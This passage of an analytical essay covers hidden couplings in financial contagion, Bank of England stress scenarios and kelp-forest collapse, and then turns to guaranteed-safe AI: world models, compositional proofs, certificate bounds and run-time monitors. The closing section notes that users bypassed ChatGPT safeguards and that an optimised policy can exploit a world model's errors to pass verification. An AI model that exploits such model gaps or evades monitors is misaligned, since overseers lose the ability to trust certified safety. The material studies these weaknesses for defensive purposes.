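| Crisis | Other markets tested | Contagion before adjustment | Contagion after adjustment |
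|---|---|---|---|
| US crash, 1987 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Mexican peso crisis, 1994 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| Hong Kong crash, 1997 | 27 | 15 | 1 (Italy) |

For example, the unadjusted correlation between Hong Kong and the Netherlands was 0.35 over the full period and 0.74 during the 1997 turmoil. Adjustment reduced the second figure to 0.40. The results hardly changed when Forbes and Rigobon used different dates, currencies or interest rate controls.

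This is a serious objection to treating every market crisis as a case of rare strong coupling. If the links were constant, a simulator with one fixed link between two markets would have the right structure. It would still have to model how volatile the first market can become, but it wouldn't need a link that switches on during crises.

The objection has limits, however, because the adjustment assumes that y doesn't affect x and that no unobserved shock hits both markets. Forbes and Rigobon call these assumptions critical, although they cite preliminary work suggesting that violations made little difference to their results. In a fire sale, both assumptions can easily fail. Fund B's sales lower the price for Fund A as well, and a bank that reduces its lending may affect both funds.

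The tests also had little power to detect a change, because crises are short. The Mexican turmoil period lasted less than two weeks. The adjusted correlation with South Korea rose from 0.06 to 0.34, but with a standard error of 0.39. In 1987, seven of the nine adjusted correlations were higher during the turmoil than over the full period, but none of the increases was statistically significant.

The choice of test contributed to this. Forbes and Rigobon divide each increase in correlation by the sum of two standard errors. The usual formula for independent samples divides by the square root of the sum of their squares, which is smaller. For the UK in 1987, it would raise the test statistic from 1.50 to about 1.86, above the 1.65 needed for significance. Neither formula is exact here, because the full period includes the turmoil period, but finding no significant contagion is clearly a weaker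 result than showing there was none.

François Longin and Bruno Solnik avoided the volatility problem in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets* (2001) by studying only returns beyond a threshold. If returns are jointly normal, the correlation among these returns should shrink towards zero as the threshold becomes more extreme. They found that large gains were consistent with this pattern, but large losses were more strongly correlated than normality predicts. Higher volatility alone would affect gains and losses equally, so it can't explain the difference. This is strong evidence against using a Gaussian copula for market crashes. It doesn't show whether the links between markets change, since a shared shock that is occasionally very bad could produce the same pattern.

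In a 2016 review, *Contagion, Spillover and Interdependence*, Rigobon concluded that no single statistical technique can deal with feedback, unobserved common shocks and changing volatility all at once. Records of who sold, when and why may therefore be more useful than a better estimate of correlation. The evidence on the gilt crisis is persuasive because it includes such records.

### What firms expected of each other

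To test whether a financial firm could survive a crisis, regulators normally give it a scenario and ask it to calculate its losses. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, the Bank of England (2024) instead gave one scenario to about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and asset managers, and compared their answers. They covered over 60 percent of turnover in the gilt market and over 90 percent of the market for leveraged LDI funds.

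In the scenario, a sudden rise in geopolitical tensions led to a two-week shock to global markets and the default of a hedge fund outside the exercise. According to the timeline on the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* page, firms described their responses in a first round that began in November 2023. A second round took account of how firms had behaved and interacted in the first.

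The largest mismatch concerned repo, short-term borrowing in which a firm sells a security and agrees to buy it back later. Many funds and other non-banks expected to borrow more through repo during the crisis. The banks had enough cash to lend, but they generally wouldn't lend more through repo at the start of the shock. They also planned to tighten the terms of existing loans, and in some cases might not renew them. When the Bank of England asked hedge funds and LDI funds what they would do if banks reduced repo lending, many said they would have to close positions, which could mean selling gilts.

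Firm-by-firm stress tests could not have revealed this mismatch. Suppose ten funds each plan to borrow an extra £1 billion from the same bank in a crisis, and the bank plans to lend nothing extra. Each fund passes its test because it assumes the loan will be available. The bank passes too, because refusing to lend protects it. Together the funds are £10 billion short, but no firm's results include this total. Each fund's test treats the loan as a fixed input, when it actually depends on the bank's decision.

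A test of the whole non-bank sector would have the same fault if its designers assumed that banks would lend. A computer model of the whole system could connect the two decisions, but its builders would have to know how banks behave in a crisis. The Bank of England says that complex behaviour under stress is hard to capture in such models.

The exercise also found that protecting one market can put pressure on another. LDI funds had larger buffers than in 2022, and when those buffers ran down, pension schemes provided more cash. This helped keep gilt sales and purchases roughly in balance. But some pension schemes raised the cash by selling corporate bonds. Together with other firms' sales, this caused a "jump to illiquidity" in the sterling corporate bond market, the report's term for when prices have to fall rapidly before enough buyers appear.

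These results depend on what firms said they would do, and a firm might act differently when its own money is at risk. One scenario also can't show how often such a crisis will occur. The links between firms have already changed too. Hedge funds used to lend more cash than they borrowed in the gilt repo market, but by 2026 they had become net borrowers, so a cut in bank lending would probably affect them more.

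### The private-markets exercise

The Bank of England launched a second exercise in December 2025, focusing on private equity and private credit. Private equity funds buy companies and private credit funds lend to them, both outside public stock and bond markets. The July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* says 46 institutions are taking part, including 17 managers of private funds. The managers reported investments in more than 520 UK companies. About 130 had private equity investment and about 440 had private credit, which implies roughly 50 had both. If a company with both fails, the fund that owns it and the fund that lent to it can lose money at the same time.

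Private assets rarely trade, so a sudden fall in market prices is less likely to link these funds than it was to link the funds in the gilt crisis. Refinancing may be a more important link. The typical company in the exercise has net debt of about six times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and half of the private loans fall due by 2030. A company may be able to repay one lender only if another is willing to lend to it.

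The scenario therefore lasts much longer than the two weeks of the first exercise. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), published on 19 June, describes a severe global recession over five years. Share prices fall by 35 percent, inflation reaches 7 percent and the UK economy shrinks by 4 percent, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026). Firms will again respond in two rounds, and the Bank will tell them how others behaved before the second. The Bank expects to publish the final report in the first half of 2027.

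## Ecology: weak links that turn strong, and barriers that hold

Ecologists have no complete diagram of which species in an ecosystem affect each other and must work it out from surveys and experiments. These usually cover a few places for a few years, so it is easy to miss an influence that is weak there at the time. Ecologists have also argued for half a century about whether links between species make a community more or less likely to collapse.

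### May's condition

In 1972, the theoretical ecologist Robert May asked when a large community with randomly chosen links recovers from a small disturbance. In the notation of Jacquet (2016), the community has S species, and any two of them interact with probability C. The effects can help or harm, and their strengths have a standard deviation of σ. Each species limits its own numbers with strength d, so it would return to its usual abundance if it lived alone. A large community almost certainly recovers if

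σ√(SC) < d

and almost certainly doesn't if the left side is larger than d.

For 100 species with C = 0.1, σ = 0.25 and d = 1, the left side is 0.25 × √10, or 0.79, so small disturbances die away. If a hot year made every interaction 40 percent stronger, the left side would be 1.11 and small disturbances would grow. A community can therefore become unstable without any single link becoming especially strong.

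*Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) explains the condition geometrically. Each pattern of disturbance grows or shrinks at a rate given by an eigenvalue of the table of interactions. In a large random community, the eigenvalues fill a circle centred at −d with radius σ√(SC). The community is stable only if the whole circle lies to the left of zero.

Allesina and Tang found that predator–prey links tend to stabilise a community, while competition and mutual benefit tend to destabilise it. If interaction strengths follow a normal distribution and every link joins a predator to its prey, the community stays stable until σ√(SC) reaches about 2.75d.

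May also found that modularity can make communities more stable. Practically none of his 12-species communities with 15 percent of the possible links were stable. When he confined the same number of links to three separate groups of four species, 35 percent were stable. Separate groups are the extreme case of Simon's nearly decomposable systems.

All of these results concern small disturbances and use the interactions that exist near the community's normal state. A predator that never eats a certain species under normal conditions counts as having no direct effect on that species, even if it would eat thousands of them after its usual prey ran out.

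### Links that are weak on average

A model that leaves out a weak link can predict larger population swings and more extinctions than really occur. Kevin McCann, Alan Hastings and Gary Huxel showed why in 1998 with models of small food webs. A predator that eats its prey very quickly tends to eat most of it, then starve and decline until the prey recovers and the cycle starts again. A weak link in the right place diverts some of the food away from this strong interaction, which makes the swings smaller. Populations then stay further from zero, so a run of bad luck is less likely to eliminate them.

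Allesina and Tang found that their predator–prey networks were less likely to be stable when weak interactions greatly outnumbered strong ones. This seems to contradict McCann and colleagues, but they asked whether populations that rise and fall will persist, whereas Allesina and Tang asked whether a large community returns to a fixed equilibrium. Neither result justifies a general rule about whether a modeller can safely drop weak links.

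A link can also look weak because strong effects cancel out. In his 1999 field experiments on the rocky Oregon coast, Eric Berlow compared plots with different densities of whelks, which are predatory snails. Whelks eat young mussels, but they also eat the barnacles among which mussels settle, so they affect mussels both directly and indirectly. Where whelks were few, their average effect on mussels was weak but varied a lot from one setting to another.

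Suppose that removing whelks halves the mussels on five shores and increases them by half on five others. The average effect is zero, so an ecologist who looked only at the average would draw no link between the two species, which would be a serious mistake on all ten shores. The coupling in this example isn't rare, and a modeller could represent it fairly easily by including whatever differs between the shores in the model.

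### Killer whales and sea otters

In western Alaska, a coupling appeared between two food webs that ecologists had mostly studied separately. Near the shore, sea otters eat urchins and urchins eat kelp, so otters protect the kelp forest. Killer whales belonged to the ocean food web, where they hunted seals and sea lions. James Estes, who had observed otters for several decades, told the Geophysical Institute in Alaska that he had never seen a killer whale eat an otter. Someone fitting a model to his observations would have had no reason to include killer whales as predators of otters.

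Otter numbers fell abruptly in the 1990s. In *Revisiting Estes et al. 1998*, Sridhar interviews Estes about the paper in which he, Tim Tinker, Terrie Williams and Dan Doak argued that killer whales were responsible. At Adak Island, otter numbers fell by 76 percent between 1993 and 1997 in Kuluk Bay, which is open to the sea, but stayed roughly constant in nearby Clam Lagoon, which killer whales can't enter. Disease or a shortage of food would probably have affected both places.

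Estes and his co-authors also estimated how many whales it would take. The region had lost about 40,000 otters in six years. A killer whale that ate nothing else might need five a day, or 1,825 a year, so the calculation is

40,000 / (6 × 1,825) ≈ 3.7 whales

This shows only that a few whales could have caused the decline, and more may have been involved if each ate otters only occasionally. But it also shows how lopsided a coupling can be, since a change in the diet of four animals would be hard to notice in a study of killer whales, yet could remove most of the otters from a long stretch of coast.

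The effects continued down the food chain. At Adak, urchin biomass rose about eightfold between 1987 and 1997, and kelp density fell by a factor of about 12. The links from otters to urchins and from urchins to kelp were already well known, so a model of the coast could have predicted these changes if the loss of otters had been supplied as an input.

Researchers still disagree about why killer whales changed their diet. Estes and his co-authors attributed it to the collapse of seal and sea lion populations, which they thought probably began when changes in the open ocean reduced the supply of suitable fish. In 2003, Alan Springer, Estes and others traced the change further back, to industrial whaling. They argued that whaling had removed the great whales that killer whales used to hunt, so the killer whales turned to seals, then sea lions and finally otters. Critics replied that there was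 little evidence that killer whales had depended on great whales, and that the declines hadn't clearly happened in that order.

A modeller who wants to add the missing link has to decide which shortage makes killer whales hunt otters, because the coupling would switch on at different times under the competing explanations. All of these explanations involve animals that a model of otters, urchins and kelp would normally leave out.

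### The collapse of California's kelp

Northern California also lost its kelp forests after the urchins' predator died off. Hunters had eliminated sea otters there in the 1800s, which left the sunflower star, a large sea star, as the main predator of urchins. In 2013, sea stars along the coast began to die of a wasting disease. The next year, a marine heatwave brought warm water with few nutrients, and bull kelp grew poorly.

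Rogers-Bennett and Catton (2019), in *Marine heat wave and multiple stressors tip bull kelp forest*, used aerial photographs and diving surveys and found that the kelp canopy shrank by more than 90 percent along over 350 km of coast.

| | Before the collapse | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sunflower stars per square metre | 0.01 to 0.12 | None seen in 2016–2019 |
| Purple urchins per square metre | 0 to 1.7 | 9.2 to 24.1 in 2018 |
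| Kelp canopy | 2.4 to 14.9 km² | Under 2 km² in 2014–2016 |
| Red abalone per square metre | 0.24 to 1.01 | 0.01 to 0.21 in 2018 |

The effect of urchins on kelp also depends on how much food there is. When kelp is plentiful, urchins can live largely on loose pieces that drift to them. From 2015, the hungry urchins fed more aggressively and grazed down living stems. The coupling strengthened because there were more urchins and each did more damage. Abalone, which also eat kelp, starved in large numbers, and California closed a recreational abalone fishery worth an estimated $44 million a year.

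The forest had survived more than a century without otters, as well as the warm water of the strong El Niño of 1997–98. Urchin larvae had settled in unusually large numbers in 1993–94 and 1998 without any sign of a collapse. An analyst could easily have concluded from these records that the system was robust, as one might about a power grid that passes every test in which only one line fails.

In *Large-scale shift in the structure of a kelp forest ecosystem*, McPherson, Finger and colleagues (2021) tested how well the physical environment alone explains the collapse. Their model related 34 years of satellite images of kelp to nine variables, including temperature, nitrate and wave height. It reproduced the kelp's response to the heatwave even when they left those years out of the fitting. But it forecast a partial recovery in 2017, when conditions improved, whereas the kelp actually stayed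 close to zero through 2019. In a model that also included the density of purple urchins, the kelp stayed low.

This is a rare direct comparison between a model with a missing link and one that includes it. The model without urchins got the first shock right but then failed because it assumed that kelp still depended only on the water. However, reliable urchin counts began only in 2003, so McPherson and colleagues fitted the second model to 14 annual values, and urchins were abundant only in the last few. The data that showed the link came from the collapse itself, so a forecaster using the same method in 2013 would have had almost no evidence of it.

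The coupling also persisted after the heatwave passed. Urchins can survive for a long time with little food, and starving ones have little nutritional value, so predators have less reason to eat them. A simulator that went back to treating kelp and urchins separately once the water cooled would have been wrong for years.

### Whether the disease and the heat were independent

The cause of the sea star disease remained unknown for more than ten years. Prentice, Crandall and colleagues (2025), in *Vibrio pectenicida strain FHCF-3 is a causative agent of sea star wasting*, identified a bacterium in four steps:

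1. They exposed healthy sunflower stars to water, tissue or body fluid from diseased ones, and 46 of 50 became ill and died. None of the stars that received heat-treated material died, and neither did any that received material passed through a very fine filter. This suggested that the cause was a living cell rather than a virus or a toxin.
2. They compared genetic material from sick and healthy stars. *Vibrio pectenicida* made up 23 to 99 percent of the bacterial sequences in samples from sick stars and less than 1 percent in those from healthy ones.
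3. They grew the bacterium in a pure culture and injected it into 20 healthy stars, of which 19 died. All the controls survived.
4. They recovered the same species of bacterium from stars that had fallen ill in the first of these injection experiments.

This evidence is strong for sunflower stars, but the disease has affected more than 20 species. *When bacteria meet many arms*, a preprint that looks for the strain in existing genetic data from other sea stars, calls it a "potential causative agent".

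The discovery leaves open whether warm water contributed to the epidemic. Rogers-Bennett and Catton report that the first local cases appeared in cold water, so the heatwave probably didn't start the outbreak there, although it may have made the outbreak worse. Prentice and colleagues found small amounts of the bacterium in many apparently healthy stars and suggest that a change in conditions, such as temperature, could turn a tolerable infection into an outbreak, a hypothesis they can now test directly.

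The answer would greatly change estimates of how often both shocks occur together. Suppose that 20 percent of decades include a severe heatwave and 5 percent include a deadly epidemic. If the two are independent, 1 percent of decades have both. If epidemics occur only in decades with a heatwave, 5 percent do. A model that includes both shocks and all the links between species could therefore still underestimate the risk of both by a factor of five if it treats the shocks as independent.

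The surveys also cannot show how much each shock contributed. Rogers-Bennett and Catton say it is unknown whether urchins multiplied mainly because their predators had died or because more young ones had settled. McPherson and colleagues report that giant kelp further south had no comparable region-wide decline. Bull kelp lives for only a year, so its forests must reproduce successfully every season, which probably made them more vulnerable.

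### When a barrier works

Clam Lagoon protected otters because its entrance kept killer whales out. Experiments with springtails, tiny wingless animals that live in soil, suggest that partial separation can also contain a disturbance. *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact* (Luis Gilarranz, 2017) describes springtails that could move between linked habitats, with many links inside each module and few between modules. The researchers disturbed the population in one habitat and measured how far the effects spread. In highly modular networks, the effects stayed within the module where the disturbance began.

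Distance alone doesn't explain this. *Networks on the workbench* (Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues, 2014), an early report on the experiment, compared habitats the same number of links from the disturbed habitat and found fewer animals in those inside its module than in those outside. The researchers counted the animals before and after the disturbance using image recognition, so the result doesn't depend on a model of how springtails behave.

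In a mathematical model of the same system, though, more modular networks supported fewer animals overall when nothing went wrong, because links help animals reach empty habitats. Under even a small local disturbance, the barriers made up for this loss by protecting most of the habitats. But the 2014 report had found no relation between modularity and the number of animals in the experiment.

FMRead's *Modularity Buffers the Spread of Spatial Perturbations in Macroalgal Networks* adds evidence from a field experiment that ran from 2019 to 2023. Researchers cleared seaweed from some patches of a network to encourage invasive algal turf, then tracked the turf's spread along the connecting corridors each summer. As the title indicates, modular networks limited the spread.

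These experiments are good evidence that weak links can stay weak during a disturbance, and a modular simulator should work well in such cases. They also give reason not to assume that every local failure threatens the whole system. But the springtail researchers built the network themselves, so they knew every link, and the disturbance began in one place. As with the pumps, barriers would not protect against a heatwave. The experiment also doesn't include anything like a killer whale that starts to hunt in a new place.

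### Linked regime shifts

Ecologists call a large, abrupt and persistent change in an ecosystem a regime shift. Examples include the loss of a kelp forest and the change from rainforest to savannah. In 2018, Juan Rocha, Garry Peterson, Örjan Bodin and Simon Levin studied how 30 types of regime shift might affect each other. They used a database, built from more than 1,000 scientific papers, that summarises the causes of each type in a diagram (Stockholm Resilience Centre, *Contagious collapses*, 2018).

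They combined the diagrams two at a time and searched for three kinds of connection. Two regime shifts share a driver if the same outside cause, such as climate change, contributes to both. A domino effect occurs when part of one shift's internal feedback drives the other. For example, nutrient pollution can use up the oxygen in coastal water, which can make nearby coral more vulnerable to heat. A hidden feedback is a loop that appears only when the two diagrams are joined, so nobody could find it by studying either shift alone.

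Of the 870 ordered pairs, 45 percent had at least one possible domino effect or hidden feedback. Roughly another 35 percent were connected only by shared drivers (common causes).

The 45 percent figure is the share of diagram pairs with a connecting path, not the chance that one collapse will trigger another. A link could enter a diagram if a single paper gave some evidence for it, and the diagrams don't show how strong each link is or how close each ecosystem is to its threshold. If a path has three links, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of being strong enough to matter in a particular place, the whole path works there only one time in eight. One link may also come from research on a lake and the next from research on a distant coast, and the two might never operate together.

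In *Structural controllability and management of cascading regime shifts*, Rocha and Crépin (2025) say that in most real settings nobody knows how regime shifts are connected, and they call for empirical work. They also simulated thousands of networks of linked lakes or animal populations and tried to restore them by intervening at selected points, but many recovered only partially. One likely reason is that the flow of pollution or animals between sites could change direction during a run, so the best places to intervene at the start were not always the best later.

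Even a recorded sequence of collapses may not be a domino effect. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) explains that if each ecosystem in a chain is close to its threshold, a collapse in the first can spread to the rest. The collapse can also skip an ecosystem with a higher threshold and affect one further along. But the same pattern can arise when outside conditions gradually push each ecosystem over its threshold in turn. To tell the two causes apart, researchers need to know how conditions changed at each site and whether the later collapses would have happened without the first. Rocha and colleagues' diagrams can help researchers decide where to look, but they don't include either kind of information.

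## How modular models are used to certify AI systems

Engineers, regulators and ecologists discovered many of these couplings only after the damage was done. Some AI safety researchers want developers to prove that an AI system is safe before they deploy it, using a mathematical model of the world in which it will act. Such a proof covers only the couplings in the model, and the leading plans for building these models at scale are modular.

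### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. They point out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They also cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade.

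Their proposal has three parts:

- The world model takes a state s and an action a, and gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
- The safety specification gives each AI policy a score between 0 and 1 in that world model, such as the probability that it causes harm.
- The verifier calculates or bounds this score, ideally with a certificate that anyone can check.

For example, an AI that controls a power grid might pass if the verifier proves that the probability of a blackout within a year is below one in a million for every distribution in the set. The AI can remain a black box, because the proof concerns only what it does.

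Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0, which means no world model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. A learned black-box simulator is level 1, and causal models fully audited by human experts are level 3. A system can mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and weaker ones of the people it deals with. At every level, the world model should include all effects relevant to safety, which means it should have no important missing links.

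The paper suggests combining approximate world models as modules and dividing a large safety proof into smaller proofs about components, although its definition doesn't require a modular model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists building systems from smaller verified components as a research direction. It describes world models with formal guarantees as still "challenging to construct".

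### What exists so far

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Its original 2024 plan was to build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", an AI system that relies on world models and proofs to limit the risks from other AI agents. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann considers timely agreement less likely and aims to make society more resilient instead.

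The programme has also dropped its machine-learning strand, which would have given one organisation £18 million to turn frontier AI into a general workflow for producing narrower, provably safe systems. That money now goes towards the modelling and proof tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to rapid advances in frontier AI, which made broader tools seem more useful than specialised AI systems to operate them.

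The plan centres on a common language in which people and AI agents can combine different kinds of model, such as differential equations for a generator and a random process for its failures. The language should handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where a modeller can assign probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a single probability. The table draws on Ammann's thesis and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, which lists the funded theory projects.

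| Part | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Common modelling language | In development. Of 22 theory projects, 15 are active and 7 have closed. |
| Rules for combining proofs | Theorems exist for several types of system. |
| Proof database for large teams of AI agents | An aim, with a list of design requirements. |
| Machine-learning workflow | Cancelled. |
| Verified software | Exists. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. |
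| Grid planning and dispatch | Listed among possible applications. |

Cybersecurity is the first application, which is sensible because programmers write the software and can list most of its internal links. For models of climate, ecosystems and economies, Ammann says the programme may have to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct. This is a large concession if the concern is missing links, because a model of otters, urchins and kelp can be consistent and still leave out killer whales.

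### Two rooms that rely on each other

Assume-guarantee reasoning is the main method for proving a system safe one component at a time. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) writes each component's contract as (A, G), where A is what the component assumes about its inputs and G is what it guarantees about its outputs whenever A holds.

Suppose two server rooms share an air duct. Let a and b be the number of degrees by which rooms A and B exceed their target temperatures. Each hour, these change according to

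a′ = 0.5a + 0.3b + d_A

b′ = 0.5b + 0.3a + d_B

Cooling removes half of each room's excess heat, the duct brings in some warmth from the other room, and heat from outside, d, adds between 0 and 2 degrees. The equipment is safe up to 10 degrees above target.

Room A's contract is that if a starts at or below 10, and b never exceeds 10, then a never exceeds 10. This holds because the highest possible value of a′ is then 5 + 3 + 2 = 10. Room B has the same contract with a and b swapped.

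Each room's safety depends on the other's, but the time delay keeps the argument from being circular. If both rooms are in range at the start, the contracts guarantee that both are in range after one hour, then after two, and so on. Without the delay, the argument would fail, because "A is in range now if B is in range now" and its reverse are both true even when both rooms are overheating.

The work saved grows quickly with the number of components. Ten rooms that can each be at 100 possible temperatures have 10²⁰ joint states, but an engineer can prove them safe with ten short proofs and a check that the contracts fit together. In *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) develop a method for finding circular contracts of this kind in networks of weakly coupled linear systems. They note that designing suitable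 contracts is much harder than using existing ones.

### The current mathematics

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, extend the method to a wide range of systems with support from ARIA. A component in their framework has a state s, an input i, an update rule u that gives the next state, and an output v(s). Let φ be the property of being in a safe state, α the assumption about inputs and γ the guarantee about outputs. The component passes if

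φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) implies γ(v(s))

For room A, φ is "a is at most 10" and α is "b is at most 10 and outside heat is at most 2". The one-line proof above establishes the first condition.

The wiring diagram, which records which outputs feed which inputs, needs its own proof. The proof must show that the components' guarantees, together with any assumption about the outside world, imply every component's assumption and the guarantee for the whole system. If the wiring and all the components pass their checks, the combined system meets its guarantee.

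A second version of the method proves stability using Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number that is zero at the desired equilibrium and falls over time if nothing disturbs the system. Connecting components weakens their tendency to settle, and the proof works only if enough of that tendency remains. The rooms have a similar requirement. Each loses half its excess heat per hour and gains 0.3 of the other's, so the excess dies away once the outside heat stops. If the duct carried 0.6 instead, the excess would grow.

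Capucci and Myers combine random components by multiplying their probabilities, as a factored world model does. Two components can respond to the same heatwave only if the diagram includes it as a shared input. The paper is about the algebra of such proofs, and Capucci and Myers leave practical tools to future work.

### A channel that nobody listed

Suppose the two cooling units also share an electrical circuit. When room A is more than 8 degrees above target, its unit draws so much current that room B's unit weakens, which adds 5 degrees to room B every hour.

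This coupling is absent on nearly all days. If both rooms start at their targets, it takes eight hours of maximum outside heat for either to pass 8 degrees. If that happens and the heat continues, the temperatures are as follows:

| Hour | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 9 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 16.4 |

Both rooms overheat, although every line of the proof is correct. Room A's contract still holds, because it applied only if room B didn't overheat. The proof for room B assumed that the room had no electrical link to room A, but the real room has one.

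Checking the wiring diagram wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the check compares only the assumptions and guarantees that someone has listed. If an engineer adds the circuit to the diagram, the highest possible value of b′ becomes 15, so the proof correctly fails and the engineer knows that the rooms need a better circuit.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In Rowhammer, a well-known type of attack, a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that it changes data in the neighbouring rows, which the software's logic treats as entirely separate.

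### What a certificate is worth

A certificate bounds the probability of harm in the model, Q(harm). The people affected care about the true probability, P(harm). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|

Harm is one of those events, so if the certified bound is β,

P(harm) ≤ β + TV(P, Q)

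Suppose the certificate proves that the probability of harm in the model is below one in a million, and the total variation distance between the model and the real system is one in a thousand. The probability of harm in the real system is then only guaranteed to be below 0.001001. Improving the proof to one in a billion would lower this bound by about a tenth of one percent, because almost all of it comes from the difference between the model and the real system.

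For the five pumps from the earlier example, the total variation distance between the independent model and the true distribution is about 0.00023 a day. Under the independent model, the probability that all five fail is about 10⁻¹⁵. The bound guarantees only that this happens on at most one day in 4,300, while the true frequency is one day in 320,000. The bound is loose because most of the distance comes from harmless days when at most one pump fails.

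Developers won't know the total variation distance and will have to estimate it. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, bounds it using the KL divergence:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √[D(P ‖ Q) / 2]

A developer using this method to show that the distance is below one in a million would need a KL divergence below 2 × 10⁻¹² nats. The independent pump model has a divergence of 0.0005 nats, which shows only that the distance is below 0.016.

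Direct observation isn't much easier. As with rare couplings in a log, ruling out an unmodelled one-in-a-million event takes about 3 million independent runs. If none of those runs caused harm, they would support the same bound on harm without any world model. Developers could, however, reuse a verified model for other AI systems.

This reuse is also limited because the distance depends on what the AI does. A model can be accurate for the actions in its training data but badly wrong for the actions of a new policy. Developers who search for a policy that scores well in the model may select one that exploits the model's errors, much as the planner in the box-pushing study chose actions where its model was wrong. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to methods for learning world models with measurable error. Those measurements would have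 to cover the states the new policy visits, including the rare ones.

Dalrymple and colleagues address model error directly. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, they note, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in the world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error of one in a million per minute, this falls from 99.86 percent for a day to 59 percent for a year. They therefore suggest that developers could approve an AI for a limited period and verify it again before extending its use.

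They also argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down, since regulators and outside experts can then challenge it. But the links included in an explicit model are much easier to see than the missing ones. A reviewer could check every line of the server-room model without thinking about the electrical circuit.

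Their other reply is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is plausible for deliberate plans but less so for accidents, because an AI can execute a plan by modelling only the parts of the world the plan uses, whereas a certificate must also cover the side effects.

### Wider envelopes and their price

One way to protect against model error is to over-approximate, which means modeling each component as able to do more than it really can. An engineer who suspected an unknown source of heat could raise the limit on outside heat from 2 to 7 degrees for both server rooms, which would cover the faulty circuit without identifying it. But the lowest temperature limit the engineer could then prove is 35 degrees above target, because 0.8 × 35 + 7 = 35. That proof is correct, but it can't show that equipment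 that fails at 10 degrees above target is safe.

Sets of probabilities offer similar protection. The model gives a range of failure rates instead of a single one, and the certificate has to hold for every rate in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues use such sets for human behaviour, which nobody can model both accurately and transparently. The table shows the effect of using sets for the five pumps, where the true probability that all five fail on a given day is about 3 in a million.

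| What the model allows | Certified probability that all five fail | Compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, each with probability 0.00105 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.4 billion times too low |
| Independent failures, each with probability between 0.0005 and 0.002 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 100 million times too low |
| Independent failures, each with probability between 0.001 and 0.5, varying by day | 0.031 | 10,000 times too high |
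| Each fails with probability 0.00105, with any dependence between them | 0.00105 | 340 times too high |
| A heatwave with the correct frequency and effect | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | Correct |

Using a narrow range around the average failure rate barely helps, because the error is in the dependence between pumps rather than in their individual rates. A range wide enough to include a heatwave gives a valid bound, but treats every day as a possible heatwave. Allowing for any dependence between pumps gives a better bound in this case and requires no knowledge of heatwaves. However, under that bound, adding backup pumps never improves the certified safety.

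*Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) shows how to combine proofs about individual components when the probabilities are uncertain. In its example, a sender has a collision with probability below 0.1. Given that bound, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8, and given the channel's bound, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. The paper's rules combine these results to prove that the receiver's bound holds for the whole system, without examining all the system's joint states.

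The rules also work when each probability can lie anywhere in a convex set, such as an interval, and an imaginary opponent picks the worst value at every step. They don't carry over directly if the opponent must pick one value and keep it throughout. A modeller who thinks a failure rate is unknown but constant may therefore have to let it vary from step to step, which can loosen the bound further.

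### Monitors and backup controllers

Developers can also accept that the model will sometimes be wrong and watch for errors. A run-time monitor compares observations with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup controller when they disagree. Ammann's plan includes this, as does the plan by Dalrymple and colleagues. The backup has to suit the situation, since switching off a self-driving car's controller on a motorway would be dangerous.

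Suppose the world departs from the model with probability δ, and the monitor and backup fail to prevent harm in a fraction r of those cases. Then

P(harm) ≤ β + rδ

With a certificate of one in a million, a model error of one in a thousand and a backup that works 99 percent of the time, the bound is 11 in a million, which is about 90 times lower than without the backup but still 11 times the certified figure.

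Developers can't learn r from ordinary days, because it has to be the failure rate during departures from the model. In the server rooms, a monitor would detect the problem at hour 9, when room B reaches 13.7 degrees although the model allows at most 8.7. Room B is already too hot by then, but there is an hour left to protect room A. An emergency cooler could do this, unless it runs on the same overloaded circuit.

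A fallback can make things worse, as in the Iberian blackout, when the grid's automatic defences raised the voltage further. That collapse was also too fast for a monitor that relies on a person to decide.

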